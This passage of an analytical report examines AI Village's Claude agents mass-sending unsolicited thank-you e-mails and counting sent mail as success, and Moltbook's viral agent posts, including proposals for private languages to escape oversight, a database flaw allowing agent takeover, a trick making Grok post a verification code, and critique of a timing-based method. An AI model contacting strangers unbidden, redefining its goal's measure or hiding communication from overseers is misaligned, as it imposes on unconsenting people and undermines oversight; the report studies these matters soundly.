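The difference suggests that the habit came from the Claude agents more than from the wording of the kindness goal. The evidence is limited because Opus 4.5 was not one of those four agents and all the agents shared a chat in which they could copy each other. In its review of 2025, AI Village also says that it ran only one copy of each model, so it cannot tell a model's lasting tendencies from the effects of what that copy had saved in its memory. Nobody has published reruns of the kindness week with fresh copies.

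The agents also departed from part of their instructions. Binksmith had said that an act counted only if the recipient appreciated it, but under Law M the agents counted an e-mail once Gmail had confirmed sending it and it appeared in the Sent folder. AI Digest's summary mentions only one confirmed positive response by Christmas Day, from a chair-caning business in Canada, so by Binksmith's rule the score was about one, not 157. His request for "as many" acts as possible pushed the agents towards volume, but the agents themselves decided to count sent e-mails.

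The review describes the spam as happening "without human prompting", but elsewhere it explains that the agents decided to send thank-you e-mails "when prompted to do 'acts of kindness'". Both statements can be true if the first means that nobody asked for e-mails. But a reader who saw only the first could easily think the agents had decided to thank people without being given any goal.

### The organisers change the rules

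Before the agents started work on 26 December, Sage added an instruction to their prompt not to send unsolicited e-mails, and it repeated this in a message. The agents stopped their campaigns and began preparing contributions to open-source projects. According to AI Digest, 37 minutes into the session Binksmith also ruled out unsolicited code changes and comments on GitHub. The agents then wrote a guide to kindness based on consent and built a prototype website where people could ask for help.

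The e-mails stopped once Sage prohibited them, even though the kindness goal was still in force. Judging by this rough before-and-after comparison, the lack of a prohibition was one cause of Pike's e-mail. Sage could have prohibited such e-mails at any time, and Binksmith conceded that the team should probably have done so when the agents began writing to organisations during the poverty goal.

Willison at first thought an instruction was a poor substitute for taking away the agents' e-mail accounts. He changed his mind because the agents could open a browser and register for free webmail. Binksmith provided the accounts because Sage wanted to see how agents handle real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event.

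### Who answers for the e-mail

Many readers held Sage responsible regardless of what the logs showed. In the discussion that suralind joined, one commenter compared the organisers to somebody who puts a car in neutral, pushes it down a hill and is then responsible for whatever happens. The comparison is sound about responsibility, and the November e-mails strengthen it because Sage had already seen what its agents did with Gmail. But Sage can be fully responsible for an e-mail that nobody there thought of sending. Unlike the car, Opus made choices, picking thank-you notes over other kinds of help and Pike over other programmers.

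Willison objected on similar grounds, writing that agents can never have "true agency" and that contacting a stranger should remain a human decision. His objection is about what people should delegate, and the logs show that Sage had delegated this decision.

Recipients also directed their anger at people. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, received a similar e-mail from Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Thanks AI!*, he described it as expressing "an emotion unfelt, with no intention whatsoever" and addressed his sarcastic reply to the "purveyors" of AI. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) describes a similar project that Pike himself worked on. In the 1980s he designed Mark V. Shaney, a fake user that posted on a Usenet forum for single people. A simple statistical program assembled the posts from other people's, and many readers thought a person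 had written them. Language Log treats that episode as the work of Pike and his colleagues, just as critics of AI Village treated the e-mail Pike received as the work of the people behind it.

Binksmith defended the experiment by saying that it is valuable to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals, and that he expected the time wasted by the e-mails to be "pretty minimal". Hawking was openly sarcastic about this defence in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*. The more substantial objection, which the value of the findings does not answer, came from a Hacker News commenter, who said that the experiment involved people who had not agreed to take part.

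Sage later reintroduced human approval for unsolicited outreach. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, in April 2026 it gave the agents a tool for requesting approval, although a bug lost all of the first day's requests. Agents must state the recipient and the content, and staff approve only messages that should provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Without approval, agents may still reply to people who write to them first and contact AI agents outside the Village.

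## Moltbook's viral posts and who was behind them (January and February 2026)

Unlike AI Village, which published its agents' logs, Moltbook published only what its agents posted. Matt Schlicht, chief executive of Octane AI, launched it on 28 January 2026, a month after the e-mail to Pike, as a forum where agents could post, comment and vote while people looked on. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, Schlicht had bought a Mac mini, installed OpenClaw on it and built the site with his agent, which he named Clawd Clawderberg as a tribute to the head of Meta. He said he had written none of the code himself.

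Moltbook looked like Reddit, with topic forums called submolts and a karma score for popular contributors. Field (2026) reported in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that the site had more than 30,000 agents on Friday 30 January and more than 1.5 million by Monday 2 February.

### What people saw

Much of the site was dull. When the blogger Scott Alexander toured it in its first days for Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the most popular post described a routine coding job, and the runner-up, in Chinese, complained about forgetting things. People shared other posts, including one in which an agent called Pith described what it was like to move from one language model to another. Another agent founded a religion, Crustafarianism, with prophets, five tenets and a scripture called the Book of Molt. Some agents wrote manifestos about overthrowing humans. After one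 agent complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", others proposed a private language for agents only.

The manifestos were not typical of Moltbook's posts. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) collected 137,485 posts from nine days and found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment. It also found that adversarial posts, such as attempts to manipulate other agents, drew six times the engagement of normal ones. The site's own users were therefore making some of its most alarming material more prominent before anyone took a screenshot.

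On 30 January Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the agents' behaviour "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. ("Takeoff" is a sudden, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability.) The next day Elon Musk wrote that it was "just the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI overtakes people. By 2 February Karpathy had called the site a dumpster fire and conceded that people had explicitly prompted or faked a lot of the content, though he still thought that a network of so many capable agents was unprecedented. Others stayed worried, and the Center for AI Safety headlined its *AI Safety Newsletter #68* "Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior".

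### Three screenshots and their owners

The best-known debunking came from Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has warned for years that AI could escape human control, so Stewart had no obvious reason to play down signs of it. On 31 January he reported on the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI uprising* quotes him as saying that two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and that the third was "a post that doesn't exist".

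Stewart could trace the two accounts because Moltbook required anyone claiming an agent to publish a code from the site on their own social media account, which left a public link between the person and the agent. That link established that the owners had a product to sell and the means to post, but not who had written the posts or decided to publish them.

One of the agents appears to have been Eudaemon_0, which campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026) confirms that its user had made the messaging app it preferred. Alexander interpreted this as excessive loyalty, "maybe with a side of direct human puppeteering". Loyalty is a reasonable guess, because an agent that has spent days helping to build a messaging app will have notes about messaging in its memory files and may bring the subject up without being told to. It also reportedly said in the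 post whose app it was, which most covert advertisers don't do. But a user who wanted publicity could easily have dictated the same post, and Stewart's tracing fits both accounts.

Later reports were more definite than the evidence. MIT Technology Review at first stated that a human had written the post Karpathy shared. It later softened that wording, but Business Today (2026) preserves the original. Peter Girnus then claimed to have written the post himself, Complex reported, which does not fit the tracing of the post to Eudaemon_0's owner. Nobody has verified his claim. Almost anyone could have posted as any agent on Moltbook in January, so a false confession was hard to refute, and a confession was weaker evidence of staging than it would normally be.

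The missing post is probably a forgery, since anyone can edit a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot. It may also have been deleted, as Moltbook's staff did remove posts, including one that Wiz had altered as a test. Moltbook did carry other posts on the same theme. Researchers later analysed more than 500 that proposed new languages, some to use less text and some to escape oversight.

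Fortune (2026) compared the alarm with one in 2017, when headlines announced that Facebook's bots had invented a secret language. It also suggested a mundane reason for agents to ask for private channels: people on Reddit do it constantly, and the models trained on Reddit. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, similarly said in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) that an agent told to go and post something will produce a Reddit comment full of AI tropes. Such imitation explains where the words come from, but not whether an agent chose to post them or its owner asked it to.

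Stewart's opening line, "A lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake", spread much more widely than his three examples. He had picked them because they were viral and concerned one subject, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the site is fake. He told Field that he thinks AI scheming is real and worth caring about, but that Moltbook is "just not a very clean experiment" for observing it, because people can steer their agents with prompts.

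### A database that anyone could write to

On the day Stewart posted, 404 Media reported that a fault in Moltbook's database let anybody take control of any agent on the site. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, had found the fault. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media checked that the agents' keys were accessible and, with O'Reilly's permission, demonstrated the problem.

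Wiz found the same hole independently and explained how it worked. Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database hosting service, and its web pages contained a Supabase key that every visitor's browser downloaded. This is normal, and safe as long as the site's owner switches on row-level security, a set of rules about which records a visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so a visitor who sent the public key with a request for the list of agents got back each agent's name and secret posting key.

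Wiz contacted Schlicht at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. A first repair at 23:29 hid the agents' keys, but outsiders could still change existing posts. Gal Nagli of Wiz showed this by replacing the title and text of a live post with a test message. Moltbook blocked such changes at 00:44 on 1 February and closed the last gaps by 01:00. It also went offline for a while and reset every agent's key.

For the site's first few days, then, even a stranger could have written a famous post or rewritten one that an agent had made, but neither Wiz nor O'Reilly identified a famous post that someone had planted this way. O'Reilly told Field that he suspected people were behind some of the most viral posts but had not yet investigated. The repair shut strangers out, but owners could still post with their agents' keys.

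News reports often treated possible human intervention as fact. iAfrica, retelling a TechCrunch article, wrote that security researchers had "determined" that the agents' apparent angst was likely the result of human intervention. But the two researchers it quotes said only that people could pose as agents. Ian Ahl of Permiso Security said that for a time "you could grab any token you wanted and pretend to be another agent", and John Hammond of Huntress said that anyone could create an account and impersonate a robot. Finding out whether people had actually written the posts would take further evidence.

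### 17,000 owners

Wiz also found that the database listed about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 agents per owner. It concluded that the "revolutionary AI social network was largely humans operating fleets of bots."

The average is misleading because a few people can register huge numbers of agents. Moltbook set no limit on registrations, and Nagli told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million. If those were part of the 1.5 million, the other half a million accounts come to about 29 per owner, and they may include further bulk registrations. Most of the accounts also seem to have posted nothing. The posts and comments that Zhang and colleagues collected came from 27,269 agents, under 2% of the number registered. That averages fewer than two active agents for each of the 17,000 owners. The comparison is rough, since the two counts cover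 different days and the researchers may have missed some posts, but it suggests that the typical owner did not run a large number of agents.

The count of owners was a good correction to the claim that 1.5 million AIs had formed a society, but it has little bearing on who wrote a given post. An owner can dictate everything their agents publish or may never look at them, regardless of how many they have.

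### People who posted as bots

Some posts on Moltbook certainly had a person behind them, because Reece Rogers, a reporter at Wired, said so and showed how. Rogers joined the site by copying the commands that agents use to register and post. According to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*, this was pretty easy with help from ChatGPT. The experiment proved that a person with no special skill could get in without stealing anybody's key, but it accounts only for Rogers's own posts.

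On 1 February an X user called KookCapitalLLC posted screenshots with the claim that everything on Moltbook was "just humans posting through the backend". The screenshots, as Daily Dot describes them, instead show that the user had directed a bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". The post was therefore dictated, or at least written on a suggested topic, and the model may have written most of the words. It is still good evidence about the anti-human manifestos because it documents a person ordering one.

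O'Reilly also got control of a verified Moltbook account in the name of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. To verify an agent, Moltbook required a code phrase posted from the owner's account on X, where Grok publicly replies to users. O'Reilly told Field that he had tricked Grok into posting the phrase. This bypassed the only check that tied an agent to a known owner, and it gave a person control of an account that readers could believe was Grok's.

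Alexander searched X for people discussing the prompts they had given their agents and found examples such as "go viral" and "post something provocative". He had only four cases and noted that owners who gave more specific instructions might keep quiet. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula named two agents, "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan", as the site's most prolific manipulators. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that the agents did not come up with this themselves and that people had instructed them.

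GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, judged most of the sample in its *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts* to be AI-written but found that the few human-written posts drew a disproportionate share of the discussion. The sample is small, and the company had an interest in showing that its detector was useful. If the result holds, the posts people noticed were less typical of agents than the ones they ignored. But KookCapitalLLC's manifesto could pass as machine-written even though a person ordered it.

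### Evidence that agents did some of it

Alexander thought that the site was not all human work because his own agent, when he asked it to take part, made comments much like everyone else's. He also argued that the comments came too fast for people to have typed them all. The strength of that argument depends on whose count one uses. Moltbook claimed 8.5 million comments by about 6 February, which would have required more than 50 a day from each of the 17,000 owners. The 345,580 comments that Zhang and colleagues collected work out to little more than two a day each, which people could have typed.

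Crustafarianism, a religion founded by an agent, is a disputed case. The agent's owner, who goes by rk, said that it happened "while I slept". Alexander doubted this because most projects on Moltbook died within hours of being announced, and he reasoned that the models of the time could only carry out tasks that would take a person about four hours. Crustafarianism lasted three days and gathered dozens of followers or more, so he suspected that a human had either guided the agent directly or given it a standing instruction to keep going.

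That is a reason to suspect that a human helped keep the religion alive. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the agent founded it alone, since the founding was well within four hours' work. A heartbeat with a memory file could also explain some of the persistence. Zhang and colleagues write that agents developed organised religion "spontaneously", but a collection of public posts cannot establish that because it doesn't include the prompts. The transcript of that night's runs would be much better evidence than rk's word or Alexander's doubts.

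A less famous episode looks more like agents influencing each other. An Indonesian owner used an agent called AI-Noon to remind his family of prayer times, and on Moltbook it took on the manner of a Muslim jurist. Eudaemon_0 then picked up the Islamic distinction between *ikhlas* (sincerity) and *riya* (showing off) and brought it up in post after post. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a feature of the messaging app kept the idea permanently in Eudaemon_0's context. If so, one person's prayer reminders and another person's software led Eudaemon_0 to keep returning to the idea, though neither person had asked for that. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by 10a Labs, describes a general pattern in which instructions people write for one agent can spread through the site and have results "that no single human directly controls."

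### Can anyone tell, even in principle?

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how material spreads online, examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days. It concluded that whether a human or an AI had written a post was "fundamentally ambiguous". O'Reilly told Field that human authorship was "close to impossible to measure" because everything arrives through the same programming interface, "so who knows what generated it before it got there." The Institute for Security and Technology found few reliable cues to whether an account belonged to an agent, a human or an impersonator.

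This is right about the text of a post, which looks the same whoever sent it. "Fundamentally" is too strong if it means that the answer does not exist anywhere. The owner's transcript may settle it, and the company that runs the model may have its own record of the request. The public could see neither of these, but Moltbook displays posting times to everyone. Those times also carry some information, and Li based a method on them.

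If nobody can tell from a post whether an agent or a person wrote it, confident debunking is also unjustified. People who wrote that the whole site was fake needed the same missing records to support their claim as people who saw a singularity.

### Who stood to gain

A token called MOLT launched alongside the site and rose by more than 1,800% within 24 hours. The rise sped up after Marc Andreessen, who had sent Truth Terminal its $50,000, followed Moltbook's account on social media. Unlike Truth Terminal's first goatse posts, which came months before GOAT, Moltbook's most famous posts appeared while MOLT was already trading, so the token could have been a motive for them. But MOLT holders gained from excitement about the site as a whole, and Stewart linked the two accounts he examined to a pair of messaging apps.

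Individual agents had coins too. According to Daily Dot, at least 19% of the site's bots seemed to be launching crypto coins. An agent called Shellraiser declared itself king and collected 316,416 upvotes, far more than any other post at the time. A Shellraiser coin soon had a nominal value of $4.35 million. Alexander was sure that a person had orchestrated the campaign, and the vote count supports him, since it exceeded any plausible number of agents reading the site. The database that Wiz examined also included an agent named KingMolt with 502,223 karma but only 18 followers. Popularity on Moltbook was therefore poor evidence of what agents liked.

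Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, also appeared in the posts. One agent said it had used its human's private key to open a market about Moltbook, but Alexander did not believe the story. In a real market on an agent's behaviour, the agent's operator could profit by ordering that behaviour. Suppose that shares paying $1 if some agent publicly threatens a strike by Friday cost 10 cents each. An operator could buy a thousand of them for $100, order the threat and collect $1,000. The price would then partly reflect how many people own an agent and want the money, so it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast of what agents do by themselves.

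### A test for machines, and a sale

Later in February Moltbook introduced a "reverse CAPTCHA", a test meant to let only machines post. Anyone submitting a post has a short time to solve a lobster-themed arithmetic problem written in scrambled text. A language model can read such text much faster than most people.

The test makes it harder to type a post by hand and send it with a plain command, as Rogers did. But a person can still post their own words by using a short script that passes the puzzle to a model, and *When Agents Talk* reports that people can also solve it manually. A correct answer shows at most that a model was available when the post went out. In the invented case of Dana and Quill, the test would inconvenience Dana only if Dana typed the sentence. If Dana ordered Quill to write it, Quill would solve the puzzle too.

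On 10 March 2026 Meta bought Moltbook for an undisclosed sum and brought its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. The sale put Meta in control of whatever server records exist but gave outsiders no new way to check who had written a post. In early June the site reported 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839, about 7%, were "human-verified". The label appears to mean that a person has claimed the agent as their own, but that owner can still post in its name.

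## Using posting times to separate agents from their owners on Moltbook

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used Moltbook's public posting times to separate agents that ran by themselves from agents whose owners were prompting them. The first version came out on 7 February 2026 and a longer second version on 12 February. In the second version, Li labels 54.8% of the classifiable agents "human-influenced" and traces none of the site's famous themes to a clearly autonomous agent.

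### How the score works

The method relies on the heartbeat, which brought agents to Moltbook at intervals of four hours or more. An agent that posts on this schedule should leave even gaps between its posts, while an owner who orders posts at odd moments should make the gaps uneven. Li measures the unevenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

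Gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours between posts give a coefficient of variation (CoV, the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours have the same mean but give 1.06. A CoV below 0.5 counts as autonomous and one above 1.0 as human-influenced. The score excludes comments because an agent can reply at once when another user mentions it.

The second version covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. It scores only the 9,838 agents that had at least five posts.

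| CoV | Label | Agents | Share of scored agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Together, 15.3% were regular and 54.8% irregular. The other 46,094 agents, 82% of the total, had posted too little to score.

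The cut-offs follow statistical convention. Li had no agents known to be prompted or left alone, so nobody can say how often the labels are wrong. Li acknowledges this and suggests controlled experiments. A basic one would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could register forty agents, prompt half by hand, leave the rest on a timer, and compare the two groups' scores.

### What an agent on a timer would score

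Even without test cases, arithmetic shows how the method treats an agent that nobody prompts. A heartbeat makes the agent look at Moltbook, and the agent then decides whether to post. Suppose it posts at each heartbeat with probability p, regardless of what it did before. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. Dividing the second by the first gives

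CoV = √(1 − p).

The CoV is below 0.5 only if p is above 0.75, so an agent has to post on more than three in four visits to count as autonomous. An agent that posts more selectively looks more human. Quill, the invented agent with 61 posts in a month, would have made about 180 visits at four-hour intervals. That makes p about 0.34 and the CoV about 0.81, so Quill would be classed as "mixed".

Skipped heartbeats alone cannot push the expected score above 1, so they do not explain the large irregular group. Some invented cases show how other ordinary circumstances can raise the score above that level.

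| Case | CoV | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An agent posts at every four-hour heartbeat | 0 | Very regular |
| It posts every four hours, but its computer is off at night (gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 12 hours) | 0.58 | Mixed |
| It publishes three posts, a minute apart, at every four-hour heartbeat | 1.4 | Irregular |
| It has eighteen gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 | 1.5 | Irregular |
| A person posts at completely random moments | About 1 over many posts | On the boundary |
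| A person writes posts in advance and a script publishes one every hour | 0 | Very regular |

Regular timing is easier to fake than Li argues. Li says that keeping it up takes sustained effort, though the paper concedes that a sophisticated operator could schedule prompts at regular intervals. OpenClaw's scheduled jobs let any operator do this with one instruction.

The real data also fit the heartbeat explanation poorly. Regular agents published a median of 11.3 posts a day, compared with 5.0 for irregular ones, but an agent that visited every four hours and posted once each time would publish only six. Many of the regular agents were probably on some other schedule, perhaps a faster heartbeat or an owner's script.

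Agents can have different rhythms without any owner stepping in. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) timed the requests that known web agents sent while carrying out tasks. ChatGPT's requests were the most unevenly spaced, Claude's were fast and consistent, and Gemini's were slow but even. These gaps within a session may be weak evidence about gaps between posts, but they are a reason not to treat uneven timing as a sign that a person is involved. Lewis argues from sub-second timestamps that people could not have been puppeteering three of Moltbook's agents.

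Another difficulty is that the score describes an account, while arguments are usually about a single post. Suppose an agent posts every four hours for ten days, but its owner once dictates a manifesto that goes out an hour after a scheduled post. The account's CoV rises from 0 to 0.10, which is still "very regular", so the manifesto would pass as the work of an autonomous agent.

Posts missing from the data distort the score in the same way as skipped heartbeats. Li describes the collection as complete, but Lewis used a public dataset with 290,251 posts from the site's first twelve days, about 63,000 more than Li's second version has for the first fourteen. Li's first version has 91,792 posts but cites a crawl by Tunguz of nearly 100,000. If a crawler catches each post with probability q, an agent that posts at every heartbeat scores √(1 − q). The second version has 0.78 times as many posts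 as Lewis's dataset, and using that ratio as q gives a score of 0.47, just inside the limit for a regular agent. If the agent also skips one heartbeat in ten, it scores 0.54 and becomes "mixed". This assumes posts went missing at random, which is only a rough approximation.

### The outage as an experiment

Moltbook went offline after the database leak and had reset every agent's key when it returned on 3 February. Li treats this as a natural experiment, an outside event that should affect prompted and unprompted agents differently. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first and that the CoV score therefore measures something real. In the second version of the paper, Li uses this experiment as the main validation.

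The outage itself makes timing irregular, because any agent that posted both before and after it has a gap of at least 44 hours in its record. The Methods section of the second version describes removing gaps of under one second as duplicate submissions, but neither version mentions removing the outage gap. If that gap stayed in, an agent that posted every four hours from the first day to the last, except while the site was down, would score about 1.02 and count as human-influenced.

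That would make the experiment partly circular, because agents that returned within six hours would tend to be irregular as a result of having been through the outage. The overall figure also includes agents that posted only before or only after the outage, which have no such gap. Li published the analysis code, which should show how Li handled the outage.

Even with the gap removed, the experiment would not show who was choosing the posts. Every agent needed a new key, which its owner normally had to supply. An agent's quick return shows that its owner was paying attention, but an attentive owner can still leave the posting to the agent.

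The second version also contradicts itself about which agents came back first. Its discussion repeats that human-influenced agents did. But in a separate analysis by date, 47.9% of agents active from 3 to 6 February were regular, up from 9.2% before, and the paper attributes this to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before the owners did because they needed no manual reconfiguration. That explanation cannot be right if the reset disabled every key. The second version also still compares the 87.7% with the first version's 36.9% instead of its own overall figure of 54.8%.

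The stated dates do not fit a 44-hour outage. According to the Methods, the outage began at about 17:35 UTC on 31 January and ended at about 13:25 on 3 February, which is nearly 68 hours. A start on 1 February, the date in Li's first introduction, would give 44 hours and would also fit Wiz's report of editing a live post late on 31 January. If the 31 January date is more than a misprint, every before-and-after comparison could be missing about a day of posts, because the Methods use that start time to define the "before" period. Four heavy commenters also have 101 comments dated 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline whichever start date is correct.

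### Where six famous themes began

To find out who started Moltbook's best-known themes, Li searched for keywords, took the earliest match for each theme and looked up its author's timing. The paper then compared how common each theme was before the outage and after the restart. The second version gives these results:

| Theme | First author's timing | Fall in share of posts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
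| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

No theme began with a regular agent, and the paper calls this independent validation of the timing score. But only four of the agents that started themes had a usable score, and only 15.3% of all scored agents were regular. Four scored agents picked at random would include no regular one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51), so the result is unsurprising even if timing has nothing to do with who starts a theme.

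An early keyword match also may not mark the start of a phenomenon. The keywords for consciousness include "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers such content unlikely to come from "an untrained system", but the agents run on trained models that can easily write it. The paper also treats the absurd humour of Crustafarianism's founding post as a sign of human composition, though models can produce that kind of humour too.

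The time of the founding post is more useful than its style. It went up at 20:40 UTC on 29 January, which was mid-afternoon in New York and before dawn in Tokyo. The time zone of the agent's owner, rk, therefore affects how likely it is that rk was asleep.

The second version also changed the rule for classifying a theme as human-seeded. The first version did so only if the theme's first author was irregular, but in the second a fall of more than half in the theme's share was enough, which moved the anti-human manifestos into the human-seeded group. "My human" would also qualify under that rule, since its share fell further than those of three themes in the group. The paper instead attributes that fall to a disruption of the platform's suggestions, which had included this theme.

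If themes became rarer because owners had to reconnect their agents, they should have recovered as owners returned, but anti-human posts kept getting rarer. Their share was 0.43% before the outage. After the restart, it was 0.14% in the first version's data, which end on 5 February, and 0.06% in the second version's, which add five days. The share would also have kept falling if the posts were a joke that people or agents had tired of. KookCapitalLLC's screenshots of a person ordering an anti-human plan are better evidence that people were behind some manifestos, though they cover only one.

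### Four accounts and a third of the comments

The paper has stronger evidence about four accounts called EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. They wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those Li had collected by 5 February, and nearly all the ones with a usable date came from that day. There were 877 posts on which at least two of the four commented, with a median of 12 seconds between their comments. Independent agents would be unlikely to keep commenting on the same posts seconds apart, so the accounts probably shared a controller or a script.

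The four accounts' share of all comments on the site was probably much smaller than a third. The second version estimates that Moltbook received 3.86 million comments in its first fourteen days, which would make the four accounts' known comments 3.4% of the total. Their true share would be higher if the collection missed some of their comments. *Form Without Function* (2026), based on a 40-day crawl, found that comments peaked at 2.2 million in one day between 4 and 6 February, several times as many as the first version had for the whole period. According to The Decoder, researchers at Zenity Labs attributed the high comment numbers mainly to the heartbeat.

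Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts with a script. Li treats mechanical timing as a sign of human control here, but as a sign of autonomy in the analysis of posts. Either interpretation may be correct in a given case, because a script and a heartbeat can both produce regular timing. Regular timing shows that the activity was triggered automatically, but other evidence is needed to show whether a person or the model decided what to write.

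Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, describe an account from a later period on Moltbook that published 6,384 posts in 15 days, an average of one every 3.4 minutes. They treat this volume as evidence of automation but do not classify the account, and they point out that one system may operate several personas.

The second version also makes a weaker case for a single operator. It reports that each of the four accounts wrote more varied comments than an ordinary account did, and describes this as either evidence against a single operator or deliberate variation. Elsewhere, it still says that one person controlled all four accounts.

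### What changed between the two versions

In the first version, other signs of human involvement seemed to support the timing score. The owners of 28.5% of very irregular agents had X accounts with no followers, compared with 18.3% of very regular agents. Irregular agents' posts also scored higher on a measure that combined promotion, signs of an assigned task and forced talk about being an AI. Li argued that if the timing score captured only random variation, "we would expect no systematic relationship with content or owner profiles."

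The second version found almost no relationship between timing and either content or ownership. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for both. The paper now says that timing, content and ownership capture different aspects of an agent's behaviour. That is possible, but by the first version's argument, random variation would produce this result.

The content comparison may also have failed because the second version used keyword rules, which are cruder than a language model's ratings and could have missed a real link between timing and content. The first version had a language model rate every post. The second says in one place that the model rated all the posts and in another that it rated none of the extended dataset. Keyword rules would not explain why the link with ownership also disappeared.

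The share of regular agents fell from 26.5% to 15.3%, probably in good part because the minimum number of posts was raised. The first version included agents with as few as three posts, and so only two gaps between posts. If someone posts at random, two gaps will give a CoV below 0.5 about 35% or 50% of the time, depending on which standard deviation formula is used. The first version counted 2,069 regular agents, while the second, with a minimum of five posts, counts 629 for the initial period.

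One finding reversed between the first and second versions of the paper. In the first, threads started by regular agents drew more comments on average than those started by irregular agents (24.8 against 21.8), and the paper suggested that agents preferred autonomous content. In the second, irregular agents' threads drew more (24.3 against 14.7), and the paper's explanation was that people write posts to attract attention. Both differences were statistically significant.

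The "decay of human influence" that Li reported is also less significant than the phrase suggests, because it mainly measures length, and replies are shorter than opening posts whichever kind of agent starts the thread. Li found that the influence of a human prompt halves in less than one level of replies. In the first version of the paper, posts in threads started by irregular agents shrank from 108 words in the opening post to 19 in replies to replies, while those in threads started by regular agents shrank from 113 words to 22.

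The author's note explains some of these problems. Li worked under "extreme time pressure" and used AI coding tools for data collection, statistics and charts. Li warned that errors might remain and welcomed independent replication.

### From uneven gaps to "humans posing as bots"

Euronews (2026) reported the first version cautiously, writing that some posts had not come from clearly autonomous accounts. Complex wrote that Li had found many humans writing in character as their agents, which posting times cannot show. Roy (2026), in *Why the “AI Agents Interacting” Story Around Moltbook Is Misleading*, wrote that academic research "links most agent behavior to human coordination". The MIT Technology Review passage that Schneier quotes attributes many viral comments to "people posing as bots" but gives no percentage.

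Joining that phrase to the second version's figure produces the claim that 54% of Moltbook's agents were humans posing as bots. The claim makes three changes to the result:

1. It drops the restriction to agents with at least five posts. The irregular group was 5,387 agents, 54.8% of those scored but only 9.6% of all the agents in the data.
2. It treats uneven gaps as proof of a person's involvement, though an outage or several posts in one visit can produce them.
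3. It turns influence into impersonation, although the model may still have written every word of a post that its owner ordered.

The share of agents under human influence may be higher than 9.6%, because nobody scored the other 46,094 agents, and some agents that posted at regular intervals may have been running an owner's script.

Judging the text instead of the timing has not produced a reliable percentage either. GPTZero found its small sample mainly AI-generated. Propensity Labs, in *Humans on Moltbook*, judged that people had probably written two-thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts, giving 70% of the weight to a language model's assessment of each post and 30% to statistics such as sentence length and vocabulary. Both results could be true because the samples differ, but people and AI models can imitate each other's style.

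Researchers still cite the timing rule. Long and Huang's *Manufactured Authenticity* (November 2026) describes it as a way to distinguish autonomous from human-directed activity. In their study of nearly a million tokens on pump.fun, they use the more careful term "automation-consistent" and say that their categories do not verify who or what ran an account. They recommend that platforms show users how activity was produced. On Moltbook, this could mean a label on each post showing whether a heartbeat, a scheduled job or an owner's message started the run. The label would have to come from the owner's computer, so a dishonest owner could still falsify it.

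## Moltbook agents that wrote faster than a person could

Li used timing to look for signs that people were steering Moltbook's agents. In *Autoreflection*, published in August 2026, Lewis instead looked for activity that only a machine could have produced. She concluded that three early agents had "machine signatures that rule out human puppeteering". This is right if puppeteering means typing the agents' posts, but a person could still have told the agents what to post.

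### What the timestamps can show

Lewis used a public dataset compiled by Xirui Li, who did not write *The Moltbook Illusion*. The dataset contains 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments by about 39,700 authors from Moltbook's first twelve days, and gives the time of each item to a fraction of a second. She measured the gaps between consecutive items by the same agent, then divided each item's length by the gap before it to get a writing speed. She counted three or more items within two seconds as a burst.

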